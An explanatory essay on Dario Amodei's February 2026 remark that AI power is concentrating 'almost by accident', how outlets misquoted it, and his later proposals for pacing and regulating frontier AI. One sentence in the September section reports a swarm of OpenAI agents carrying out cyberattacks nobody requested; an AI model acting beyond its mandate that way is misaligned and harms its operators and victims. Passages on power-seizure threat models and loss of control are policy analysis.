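# Dario Amodei's remark that AI power is concentrating in a few companies "almost by accident"

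## What Amodei said to Nikhil Kamath

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. On 24 February 2026 the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath published a long video interview with him. About twelve minutes in, Amodei said that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the concentration of power in AI, and that it was happening "almost overnight, almost by accident". The remark is interesting in large part because Anthropic is one of the companies he was talking about. He made it in the middle of a longer answer, and the rest of that answer complicates it.

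### Amodei, Anthropic and scaling laws

Amodei came to AI from biology. He studied physics as an undergraduate, earned a doctorate in biophysics, and then did research at Stanford's medical school, where he looked for proteins that might serve as markers of disease. He says he was starting to despair of humans ever understanding such complicated biology when he noticed the early successes of neural networks, the kind of software behind today's AI. He worked at the Chinese internet company Baidu and then at Google, joined OpenAI a few months after it started, and led research there for several years.

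He left to set up Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five others. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Kamath put its value at $380 billion to $400 billion when the two men spoke. Its public share offering in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion.

Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), in a podcast with Daniela Amodei, introduced Anthropic as one of the world's leading "AI frontier companies". A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI and Google DeepMind are other examples. "General-purpose" means that a single model can translate, write software and answer questions about a story, whereas older programs each did one job. There are few such companies. In the interview, Dario Amodei discussed SB 53, a California law that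 makes large frontier developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. He said the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so it really covers only Anthropic and "three or four other companies".

These companies are built on a belief in scaling laws, the regularity that AI models get predictably better as their makers give them more data, more compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI) and a larger size. Asked to explain this simply, Amodei compared it to a chemical reaction. A fire needs several ingredients in proportion, and the reaction stops if one of them runs short. In AI the ingredients are data, compute and model size, and the product is intelligence, by which he meant measurable abilities such as translating or writing code. TeamDay's *Dario Amodei*, a written summary of the video, quotes the comparison in the same words as the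 published transcript.

The comparison conveys the need for balance but leaves out how regular the improvement is. Each tenfold increase in an ingredient cuts a model's error in predicting text by roughly the same proportion, as long as the other ingredients keep pace. Amodei said he first saw signs of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. He had told Fortune (2023) more bluntly that "if you pour more compute into these models, they'll get better and better", with almost no end to it. Compute is very expensive, so if he is right, a company that can pay for more of it can expect to have a better model, and the pattern starts to affect who holds economic power.

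### The interview and the question

Kamath co-founded Zerodha, an Indian stockbroker, with his brother Nithin. He is not a programmer, and he told Amodei that he had hired a developer to sit with him for a couple of hours a day and teach him to use AI tools. He has some connection to the industry, as he also mentioned that he was investing in an Indian data-centre business.

New India Abroad's *Nikhil Kamath, Anthropic CEO on AI's biotech impact* describes Kamath's podcast, People by WTF, as a series of long conversations with leaders in business, technology, policy, culture and academia. Kamath told Amodei that he speaks mainly to aspiring entrepreneurs in India.

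Kamath and Amodei recorded the episode in Bangalore, Kamath's home city, during Amodei's second visit to India. It runs for 68 minutes and is titled *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready*. The title refers to Amodei's image of a wave that people can see on the horizon but explain away as a trick of the light. Most of the episode is about other subjects, such as jobs, the Indian IT industry, machine consciousness and new medicines. The Free Press Journal's *'AI Tsunami' Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026), an agency story about the interview published the next day, did not mention the concentration of power.

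The subject came up after Kamath remarked on how animated Amodei was and asked whether he had ever taught. Amodei replied that he had been aiming to become a professor but left the academic path because AI research needed a lot of computing power, most of which was in industry. He said he sometimes thought he was "still like a professor at heart".

Kamath replied that if AI now determined which industries got what, Amodei was "probably the most relevant person in the world". He then asked, in a fairly friendly way, whether Amodei himself, who had been on the way to being a teacher, was "best equipped" for the position he was now in.

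### The answer, in order

Amodei began by disputing the premise. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2026), he said that many people are relevant in different ways. He noted that some companies make chips and others make the equipment that chip factories use. Several, including Anthropic, train models, and many more build applications on top of them. He said governments and civil society also have a say. He hoped that more than "one tiny set of people" would matter, and said Anthropic was trying to broaden the set.

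This reasonably corrects the idea that one man is the most relevant person in the world, but it is weaker evidence that power is widely spread. A long supply chain can still have very few companies at one stage, and in his own count for SB 53, Amodei put four or five at Anthropic's.

He then conceded that the question was fair and offered "one way" of interpreting it. He said there was "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies", which were growing very fast and seemed likely to power much of the economy before long. Kamath had asked whether Amodei was the right person, but Amodei talked about how people come to be in such positions and never said whether he was best equipped. Perhaps the remark about randomness was a modest answer, because if the leaders got their positions largely by luck, nobody chose them for their fitness to lead.

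Amodei then said, in the sentence that the press picked up, that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable with the amount of concentration of power" and that he had said so in public before. He had indeed warned in a television interview in November 2025 against leaving AI's future to a few industry leaders, himself included, as Rogelberg (2026) recalled in *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* five days before the Kamath interview. A month before the Kamath interview, Amodei (2026) had also written in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power".

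He then named two checks, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and government. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and they appoint a majority of the company's board. He called the Trust "some check on what one single person is doing". He also favoured regulation that was "proactive" but "sensible", meaning that it should not slow the technology down, because he said the people and the governments they elect should have a say in how AI develops.

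The Trust addresses control inside Anthropic and the danger that one executive has too much of it. Regulation gives elected governments some authority over what the companies do. Amodei had just brought up the companies' growing place in the economy, but neither check, as he described it, would increase the number of companies at the frontier or reduce the share of the economy that comes to depend on them.

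He finished by describing much of his work as an attempt to "preserve a balance of power against the natural grain of this technology". Kamath then asked whether people in Amodei's position simply have to project this sort of humility. A little later, he asked whether regulation would make it harder for newcomers to compete.

### How reliable the wording is

The Singju Post's third-party transcript has been tidied, and other versions of the answer differ from it slightly. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort with the 'overnight' and accidental* (Angelo, 2026), a magazine article from the day the video came out, has "openly, publicly" where the transcript has "openly and publicly", and "it seems like" where the transcript has "it seems", but neither difference changes the meaning.

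A third difference matters a little more. In the transcript, "almost overnight, almost by accident" follows a dash at the end of the sentence about Amodei's discomfort. Angelo gives it as a new sentence: "I would say almost overnight, almost by accident." Flecto's *The AI Tsunami is Here & Society Isn't Ready* (2026), a machine-written summary of the video, does the same. Transcribers tend to drop phrases like "I would say" to make speech read smoothly, so Amodei very probably said it.

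With those words restored, the famous phrase is looser than it looks in print. The transcript's punctuation makes the accident part of the view Amodei had already stated "openly and publicly, not for the first time". In the other version, the discomfort is the settled view, and the accident is a description he came up with as he spoke. Both versions keep the two "almosts". The transcript and Flecto agree on the closing phrase about the "natural grain".

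Accounts of where the remark falls in the conversation are less dependable. In the transcript, it comes well before Kamath compares Amodei to a rich man who says that capitalism is bad. Flecto places it in the same chapter as that comparison, starting at 31 minutes, which would make it a concession in response to Kamath's criticism. But Flecto also lists an on-screen graphic about the Trust at 12:18, which fits the transcript's order. New India Abroad reports that the episode concludes with the concentration of power, but the transcript ends with advice on learning to use Claude and a question about what Amodei knows that others do not.

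People who retold the remark also made it stronger, starting with the host. In his notes to the episode, Kamath wrote that Amodei argues that the "absurd concentration of power" in AI is "a massive problem". Amodei used neither "absurd" nor "massive" in his answer; he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable", which leaves open whether he was more uneasy than that.

### Randomness, discomfort and accident

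Amodei's answer had distinct parts and was more specific than saying that a few companies became powerful by luck and he wishes they had not.

The randomness is in which people and companies lead. Other people could have ended up running these companies, or other companies could have ended up in front, and power over the economy could have been just as concentrated. Testing this claim would require finding out how close the rivals came and what separated them from the winners.

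The discomfort is about how much power a few companies hold, whether or not they got it by luck. Someone could believe that all of these executives earned their positions and still think they control too much. Whether the discomfort is warranted depends on how concentrated the power is and what limits the people at the top. Amodei did not say exactly what kind of power he meant. His mention of the economy suggests economic power, and his appeal to voters and governments suggests he was also worried about political power.

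"Almost by accident" is a claim about how power became concentrated, and the natural reading is that nobody intended it. Evidence that the companies' founders foresaw the concentration or worked towards it would count against the claim.

That last claim seems hard to reconcile with the end of the same answer, where Amodei says that a balance of power goes against the natural grain of AI. This implies that the technology tends to concentrate power unless somebody resists. If so, the concentration was to be expected, and "accident" seems the wrong word for it. It is also unclear why AI would have such a tendency if the concentration was an accident that might easily have turned out otherwise.

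One could try to reconcile the two by saying that the technology determines that there will be only a few winners, and chance determines who they are. This fits what Amodei said about randomness, but it fits "almost by accident" less well, because he used that phrase to describe the concentration itself, not who ended up at the top.

Other parts of the interview contain evidence for both sides. Amodei said he left academia because the computing power was in industry, which suggests that the nature of the field favors concentration. So does his claim that customers have a very strong preference for the best model and, within a range, care little about price. But he also said that he and his co-founders had expected AI to have enormous economic and geopolitical consequences, and he closed by saying that one can almost "predict the future for free" by extending a simple curve. These views are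 hard to square with his being taken by surprise "almost overnight".

However, Amodei also recalled that many people inside and outside OpenAI did not believe in scaling, and that he and his colleagues had to argue the case to its leadership. He said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but held it back for fear of starting an arms race, a decision that "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". In these episodes, the companies' relative positions depended on what a few people happened to believe and chose to do. Such choices hardly follow from the nature of the technology, but because they were deliberate, "accident" does not describe them well either.

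## How Fortune, Benzinga and Mint reported the remark

Fortune, the American business magazine, published Angelo's report on the same day as the video. The report quoted Amodei's main sentences almost word for word, including "at least somewhat uncomfortable" and both "almosts". But the headline and the sentences around the quotations are stronger than anything Amodei said, and other websites later attributed some of that language to him.

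### Fortune's version

In the headline, Amodei's "at least somewhat uncomfortable" became "deep discomfort", which he never expressed to Kamath. The headline also left out both uses of "almost", so the concentration of power became simply "accidental".

However, he had told Anderson Cooper on the CBS programme 60 Minutes in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". Rogelberg quoted that line in Fortune five days before Angelo's article came out, so Angelo or an editor probably had the stronger phrase in mind.

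If so, the headline reports a real opinion but attributes it to the wrong conversation. Amodei talked to Cooper about who makes the decisions about AI, and to Kamath about how much power the companies hold. These are slightly different issues, because a company could dominate the economy while regulators made most of the important decisions about its products, and a fairly small company could make dangerous decisions with nobody to stop it.

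Angelo's summary also changes what the discomfort is about. He writes that Amodei and other architects of AI are "deeply uneasy about how quickly and accidentally that power has concentrated", though he quotes only Amodei. In the transcript, Amodei is uncomfortable with "the amount" of concentration, and "almost overnight, almost by accident" describes how it happened. Someone who objects mainly to the speed and the accident might accept the same few companies holding this power if they had gained it in a more orderly way.

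The biggest change in the body of the article is to Amodei's point about luck. According to Angelo, Amodei said that part of the reason some AI companies had accumulated so much power "came down to pure chance". Amodei's phrase was "a certain randomness", and he used it about how a few people end up leading these companies. He came closest to Angelo's version with "almost by accident", which does describe the concentration itself but is much weaker than "pure chance". Angelo does hedge with "part of the reason", and he prints the quotation directly below, where an attentive reader can see the difference.

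Most of Angelo's supporting evidence is about personal wealth. He cites a Financial Times estimate that AI investment added $550 billion to the net worth of American technology billionaires in 2025. He also mentions the $1 trillion pay package that Tesla's shareholders approved for Elon Musk, and Amodei's warning in his January essay of "personal fortunes well into the trillions". Angelo also reports that Amodei and his six co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth.

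Personal fortunes are a reasonable subject for a business magazine, but Amodei did not mention them in his answer to Kamath. He talked about companies that would power much of the economy, and about voters and governments having a say. Musk's pay is especially weak evidence about frontier AI companies because it comes from a carmaker. Angelo's best example is the trillion-dollar fall in software shares after Anthropic released tools for sales and finance work. That at least shows that investors saw one AI company's product as a threat to a whole industry, which is much closer to the economic power Amodei had in mind.

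### How Amodei acquired a historical comparison

Angelo's article begins in the Gilded Age, the late nineteenth century in the United States, when a few industrialists dominated railways, oil and steel. He describes 18 November 1883, "the Day of Two Noons", when American and Canadian railway companies replaced local times with four time zones and many clocks struck noon twice. Angelo takes this as a sign that industrialists like the railway magnate Cornelius Vanderbilt were powerful enough to control time itself, although Vanderbilt had died almost seven years earlier. He then writes that "a new kind of concentration" is emerging today, and only then introduces Amodei.

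The whole passage is Angelo's own. It does not quote Amodei, and The Singju Post's transcript has nothing like it. Amodei does not mention Vanderbilt, the railways, the Gilded Age or any other period of corporate concentration. Kamath brings up the steam engine, but to ask whether workers in Indian IT companies will end up like the people who operated it. When Kamath compares Amodei to a rich man who says capitalism is bad, Amodei rejects the comparison and says he is more like a rich man who thinks capitalism is a force for good but has to deal with problems such as pollution and inequality.

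A short market-news item about the interview nevertheless says that Amodei "compared today's AI expansion to periods of extreme corporate concentration". The item appears to come from Benzinga, an American financial news service, but the only evidence for this is its format. Benzinga's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns One Wrong AI Bet Could Bankrupt The Company*, published eight days before the interview, has similar short paragraphs reporting what various people said, with stock symbols after company names.

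Whoever wrote the item was most likely working from Angelo's article and mistook his introduction for a summary of Amodei's views. This is an inference, but the item's wording is fairly good evidence for it. The same sentence of the item has Amodei "noting" that a small number of American and Chinese labs dominate advanced AI. Amodei did not say this to Kamath either, but Angelo wrote in his own voice that "a handful of AI labs in the U.S. and China" dominate the field.

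It would also have been odd for Amodei to say this in that interview, because he was rather dismissive of Chinese models. He told Kamath that many of them were distilled from the big American labs' models, meaning that their makers had trained them on those models' outputs. He added that they were built to score well on standard tests, and that some had done much worse on an unpublished test. Somebody summarising the interview itself would be unlikely to think that he had grouped the two countries' labs together.

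Other details also suggest that the item descends from Angelo's article. It describes Amodei as uncomfortable with "how quickly" influence has accumulated, which is Angelo's version of the complaint. It also includes the founders' pledge, the stock-market reaction to new AI tools and the phrase about trillion-dollar fortunes, all of which Angelo had gathered from outside the interview. But its description of Amodei as "somewhat uncomfortable" comes from the quotation, not the headline. It omits the "at least", which makes him sound slightly calmer than he did in the interview.

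The item presents the comparison between today's fortunes and those of the Gilded Age as something Amodei said on the podcast. He did make that comparison in his January essay, but the item discusses the essay separately, several sentences later, so the writer does not appear to have been referring to it here. The mistake is easier to miss for anyone who has read the essay, because they would find the comparison believable.

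Benzinga's article from the week before carries a notice that AI tools helped produce it and that editors reviewed it. There is no evidence that software wrote this particular item, and a person summarising someone else's article in a hurry could easily have made the same mistake.

It is unclear whether Mint, the Indian business newspaper, repeated the comparison, so its coverage cannot count as support for it. Copies of Angelo's article on other websites add no further support, because they all repeat the same reporter's account.

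### Indian coverage

Indian outlets gave less attention to the remark about power. The agency story in The Free Press Journal left it out and focused on the "tsunami". Telecomlive's report on the episode's trailer, *Teaser for Nikhil Kamath's podcast*, also leads with the tsunami.

Telecomlive reported that Amodei did not want the future of AI left to a small group of leaders, himself included. Amodei does not say quite that in the transcript. The wording is very close to what Fortune had reported about the 60 Minutes interview a few days earlier, so Telecomlive may have taken it from there. Still, it is a fair description of what Amodei told Kamath about broadening the set of people who matter and giving voters a say. Telecomlive's short report on a trailer thus conveyed a point missing from Fortune's much longer article on the full interview.

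### Later misattributions

Some later accounts separate the remark from the Kamath interview. You On AI Encyclopedia's *Concentration of Power (AI)* places "almost overnight and almost by accident" in its account of the 60 Minutes interview, which took place three months earlier. In its web summary of the January essay, CallSphere writes that Amodei expressed "deep discomfort with how quickly and accidentally power has concentrated" in the essay, but those are Angelo's words, from an article published a month later. These mistakes make the idea of an accident look like a settled view that Amodei had been repeating for months, when he may have come up with the phrase while answering Kamath.

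### What the reports left out

Immediately after the widely quoted sentence, Amodei named Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and government regulation as checks on the power he was worried about. Angelo mentions the Day of Two Noons and Musk's pay but neither of these checks. The market-news item also omits them.

Without the checks, the remark sounds as if the head of a powerful company is admitting that things have got out of hand and apparently has nothing to suggest. In the full answer, he describes a problem and then offers his company's governance and his preferred kind of regulation as part of the solution. That may make him look more responsible, or more self-interested, because he is using the problem to recommend Anthropic. Either way, the second half of the answer is more useful for judging him, because people can check who appoints Anthropic's board and which companies a law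 applies to, but not how uncomfortable he feels.

In Fortune's earlier article on the 60 Minutes interview, Rogelberg reported both Amodei's discomfort and his view that AI should be more heavily regulated, with fewer decisions left to the heads of big technology companies.

The omission is stranger in the market-news item, because about half of it is about AI policy and investment. It covers the $65 million that Meta spent on supporting state politicians friendly to AI, the investor Kevin O'Leary's argument that strict European rules had driven innovators to America, and the AI researcher Stuart Russell's warning about developing AI without stronger oversight. Yet it leaves out Amodei's own call for regulation, which he made in the answer the item was about.

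Angelo's Fortune article also left out Kamath's side of the conversation, including his questioning of Amodei's sincerity. It ends with Amodei's statement that "warning about risks is not in our commercial interest", which Angelo presents as Amodei's explanation of his motives. In the interview, Amodei said this to defend his sincerity after Kamath asked him about projecting humility. Kamath then suggested that regulation might lead to regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei disagreed and pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies.

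The reports also omit the end of the answer, where Amodei said he was trying to preserve a balance of power "against the natural grain of this technology". This omission changes the meaning of "almost by accident" more than any other. Angelo told readers about "pure chance" and an "accidental" concentration, but not that Amodei had gone on to attribute the concentration partly to the technology itself.

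## Amodei's view that AI concentrates power and institutions must counter it

Amodei's statements before and after the interview together make a more serious case than his short answer to Kamath. A month before it, he published a long argument that AI might let a small group take control of a country. By November he had gone further, and wanted governments to be able to stop companies like his from training a model.

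### Before the interview

In the 60 Minutes interview of November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to make decisions about such an important technology. Amodei answered, "No one." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* pointed out that Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test their products for safety, so the companies largely had to police themselves. Ordinary legislation would therefore have partly addressed his complaint.

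A year earlier, in November 2024, he had described a broader worry to the podcaster Lex Fridman. He said he was optimistic about people finding meaning in a world with powerful AI, but worried about economics and the concentration of power, and especially about the abuse of power. He did not explain in either remark why AI would concentrate power.

### How a small group could seize power

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought this might be one or two years away but could take considerably longer. Part of the essay is about what would happen if someone already powerful controlled that country.

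His main point is that rulers have always needed other people, such as soldiers to shoot and officials to spy, and some of them will refuse. AI could do these jobs instead. Armed drones could suppress dissent, and a model could read a whole population's messages and list everyone who disagreed with the government. Chatbots that people had talked to for years could shape their opinions, while the same AI advised the ruler on strategy. Amodei fears there will be too few "fingers on the button", letting a handful of people run an army without anyone else's cooperation.

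He also doubts that the victims could defend themselves without comparably powerful AI of their own. Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so whoever is ahead may get further ahead. Amodei concludes that an authoritarian country must not get powerful AI first. The same reasoning applies to companies. A company whose models sped up its own research could leave its rivals behind, and they would then be much less of a check on it.

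Amodei lists AI companies fourth among those who might use AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. He admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say. He includes them because they have the data centres, the best models and the most expertise in using them, and some are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. They lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what they would have to do to seize power would be illegal or at least very suspicious, but he thinks a company could use its products to "brainwash" its users.

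Putting companies last makes sense as long as the law restrains them, but a company with enough influence over the government might be able to get the law changed. Amodei also worried that a small group could become rich enough to control government policy, while ordinary people lost their influence because the economy no longer needed their work. He thought this was already starting to happen. AI data centres accounted for a substantial part of American growth, which tied the government's interests to those of the big technology companies, and the companies had become reluctant to criticise the government.

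Amodei proposed fairly modest safeguards for companies. He wrote that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, was unlikely to be enough. He wanted people to watch AI companies carefully and limit their ties to government. He also saw value in companies promising not to stockpile military hardware, let individuals use large amounts of compute without accountability, or use their products for propaganda.

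The promise about compute is the most interesting because it is aimed at a chief executive or other insider who quietly uses the company's models for his own ends. But outsiders would need a way to check that the company was keeping it, and in January Amodei was only suggesting that companies might make it voluntarily.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Three days after Kamath published the interview, Amodei had to defend his own company's power. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that restricts military contractors' dealings with a company. Anthropic had refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without any human involvement. Amodei said the company accepted 98% or 99% of what the Pentagon wanted to do.

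Hours later, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked him why Americans should trust the head of a private company with these decisions instead of the federal government. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he gave two main reasons. He said a private company can choose what to sell, and the Pentagon was free to use another supplier. He also thought Anthropic was a good judge of what its models could do reliably and of where the law had not kept up with the technology. For example, the government could legally buy data about Americans in bulk and have AI analyse it. But he agreed that it was "not tenable" in the long term for a company and the Pentagon to argue over these decisions, and he said Congress should decide.

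The point about other suppliers holds only if several of them have comparable models. If control of AI were as concentrated as Amodei fears, one company's refusal would be close to a veto. He also told Kent that military officers had said losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months, or maybe longer. If they were right, Anthropic already had a lot of power over the Pentagon, at least in the short run.

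Kent asked how Congress could catch up if AI kept moving so fast. Amodei replied that there was "only catching up once", because the issues were few. That seems optimistic, since by June he was writing that the cybersecurity risks of the newest models would not be the last risks society faced. Each new risk could give a company another reason to set its own limits while it waited for Congress.

Amodei was more convincing on weapons. He asked Kent to imagine one person or a small group coordinating 10 million drones. Human soldiers belong to a chain of accountability and use their common sense, so a drone army needs another way to settle "who is holding the button and who can say no". One could ask the same about Anthropic, whose unelected leaders had just said no to an elected government. Amodei could fairly answer that refusing to help with something is a much smaller power than being able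 to do it.

### Checks on both governments and companies

Amodei made the point more generally in June, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI would soon be too capable to be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and that both needed checks and balances. He noted that companies had sometimes become powerful enough to capture the state or act like one, citing the Gilded Age and the East India Company, the British trading company that came to rule much of India. The market-news item had already attributed a comparison between AI companies and earlier corporate powers to his appearance on Kamath's podcast four months before.

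He proposed that AI companies follow rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Independent testers would examine any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release if the risk was unacceptable, but only on these four grounds and with protections against political favouritism.

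This went much further than the transparency laws, such as SB 53, that Anthropic had supported until then. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios judged that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. Axios also expected people to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

In the September interview reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI is a "warning sign"* (2026), Amodei said it was strange that private companies were building this technology, but he preferred shared governance to sole control by the government. This fits what he had written in June. A government that took over the companies would remove their executives from power, but it would also combine the best AI with an army and a police force, the combination he fears most.

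He changed his mind more clearly about speed. In January he had called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

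The reversal is smaller than it looks, because the January essay had already allowed for a "slight moderation" in pace if export controls on chips held China back, and in September Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting. His reasons for pacing were mostly about safety, but he added that it would give the public more time to deliberate about how to use AI.

### The powers he proposed in November

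Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. In it, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and rules for pacing the frontier as a whole.

The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the government could block an internal training run as well as a release. A qualified agency would also stop models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh thinks this comes close to "a license to train", and that it was the most far-reaching idea in the essay but got the least attention.

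He is right that it matters, particularly for the concentration of power. The June proposal let the government block a model's deployment. But a company could keep its best model to itself and use it to seize power, or just to leave its rivals behind. A rule about public releases might never affect that company, while a rule about training would. Evaluators with the same access as employees might also notice someone using a model in an unusual way.

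The November plan also partly answers an objection from Dave Karpf, a scholar of political communication. Amodei had compared outside evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank regulators are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Under the plan, the government could at least stop a company's training, but the evaluators would still depend on an agency willing to act on their findings.

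The speed limit would make companies wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's companion post, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it still allows safety and security work, and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. If AI's help with research would let a leading company extend its lead, a mandatory wait should make that harder, though two weeks is very short.

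All this would give a lot of power to whichever agency decided what companies could train. Amodei asked for a defined administrative process so that its decisions would not be arbitrary or secret. After the fight with the Pentagon, he had good reason to worry about such decisions. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and courts to hold companies liable for harm even if they had followed the rules. The same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay that also called for limits, but Parekh notes that they gave the government no role in enforcing them.

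### The argument, step by step

Amodei has never set out his whole position in one place, but it amounts to roughly this:

1. AI may soon do most of the work for which powerful people have always needed other people.
2. Only a few organisations can build the best AI, and a leader may get further ahead because its models help to build their successors.
3. Existing checks on power mostly rely on people being able to refuse, or on laws written for weaker technology.
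4. So without new checks, a small group could come to control a government or an economy.
5. Stopping AI is not a realistic way to prevent this, because authoritarian states would keep building it.
6. Therefore, careful companies should build AI, and new institutions should limit both companies and governments.

The idea that a leader will pull away is one of the less secure steps in Amodei's argument. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as writing in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If no company has pulled away after years of competition, rivals may keep one another in check for longer than he fears. But he thinks AI has been drastically speeding up its own development only since about the summer of 2026, so the earlier gaps may be little help in predicting later ones.

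Even if nobody can stop AI, it does not follow that Amodei should help to build it. That conclusion also requires the claim that things will go better with Anthropic at the frontier than without it.

### Why he keeps building

Amodei argues for this claim in the November essay. Soon after moving from biology to AI, he came to think that the technology was dangerous, but that how dangerous it was depended on how people built it. He thought a careful company could develop better safeguards and show that they were compatible with commercial success, and that other companies would copy them. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

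For example, Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

This plausibly explains how safety practices spread, but it has much less to do with power. If OpenAI copies Anthropic's test for biological weapons, the world may be safer, but the two companies are just as powerful as before. The part of his case that concerns power is the argument about authoritarian states, which gives companies in democracies a reason to stay ahead of China but doesn't settle how much power those companies should have at home.

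Amodei acknowledges a "real tension" in his strategy. A leading company can do more to pull others upward, but being ahead also accelerates the field. So by his own theory, Anthropic has a reason to seek the kind of position that makes him uncomfortable. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that the company could set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that it could, but says the effect would be weaker. A lot depends on how much weaker, and an anecdote about recruits is not enough to establish that.

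A company can consistently believe that AI tends to concentrate power and still build it. If the other companies would have gone ahead anyway, Anthropic's presence may have made power slightly less concentrated by giving customers and governments one more supplier to choose from. This defence is weaker the further Anthropic is ahead of the other companies.

The phrase "almost by accident" is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essays, which add to the doubts that the interview itself raises. In January, he wrote that the creation of powerful AI was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor. In June, he wrote that people like him "could see clearly where the exponential was going" for years before most policymakers could. He may not have foreseen exactly how few companies would lead, but the concentration of power should not have greatly surprised him.

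If Amodei meant only that nobody was aiming for this concentration of power, "side effect" would have been a better description and would have fit the rest of his views. Few people would say that a factory owner polluted a river by accident if he knew his waste would end up there, even if he would have preferred a clean river.

### Do his proposals address power?

*When Power Writes the Rules*, a critique of Amodei's June proposals, argues that every section of his June essay is about risk, wealth or both. It argues that Amodei never says power will concentrate wherever AI capability does, although his argument implies it.

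This objection is wrong as stated. A whole section of the June essay is about the power of the state, and in it Amodei warns of a "surprise seizure of power" that others besides governments might attempt. A better version of the objection is that all four of the specific policies in that section restrain governments. He wants accountability to courts and legislatures for autonomous weapons, a ban on their domestic use, an end to the government's purchases of bulk personal data, and a right for people facing government action to use AI as good as the government's.

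For companies, Amodei refers back to his safety rules and calls for more separation of power than is usual, citing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as one example. The safety rules let the government act on four dangers, which do not include an executive using a safe, obedient model to gain political influence. The November plan reaches further into the companies, but its thresholds still concern the model's safety and security rather than how powerful its owner has become.

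So most of his proposals, like the two checks he named to Kamath, would only restrict what the companies may do with their power, without much reducing it. He does support higher taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies in particular, which would spread some of the money around, but the same few companies would still control the models.

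## The critics' views: spread AI widely, or take it out of private hands

Amodei has critics who agree that AI is concentrating power but reject his way of dealing with it. Some think the rules he proposes would make the problem worse, and would rather rely on competition and on models anyone can download. Others think no private company should have this much power, even if its chief executive is uneasy about it.

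Kamath raised the first objection soon after Amodei's remark about concentration, suggesting that regulation would bring "some kind of a regulatory capture" and make things harder for newcomers. According to The Singju Post, Amodei replied that he did not agree "at all" and cited SB 53 as evidence.

### Which companies SB 53 covers

Amodei has the law's revenue threshold of $500 million right, but he overstates the exemption for companies below it.

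According to a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, the state's law defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Most of the law's duties apply only to large developers. But every frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its model, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The report covers details such as the model's release date, intended uses and any restrictions on use.

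This is a small burden, because a company that can pay for that much computing can afford to write a few pages about it. Most AI start-ups build on other companies' models and never train anything so large, so the law does not apply to them.

The law does not name the companies it covers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google almost certainly meet its tests, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI probably do, which would fit Amodei's count of four or five. Because the law includes affiliates, a new AI lab inside a big bank or retailer would count as large from its first day.

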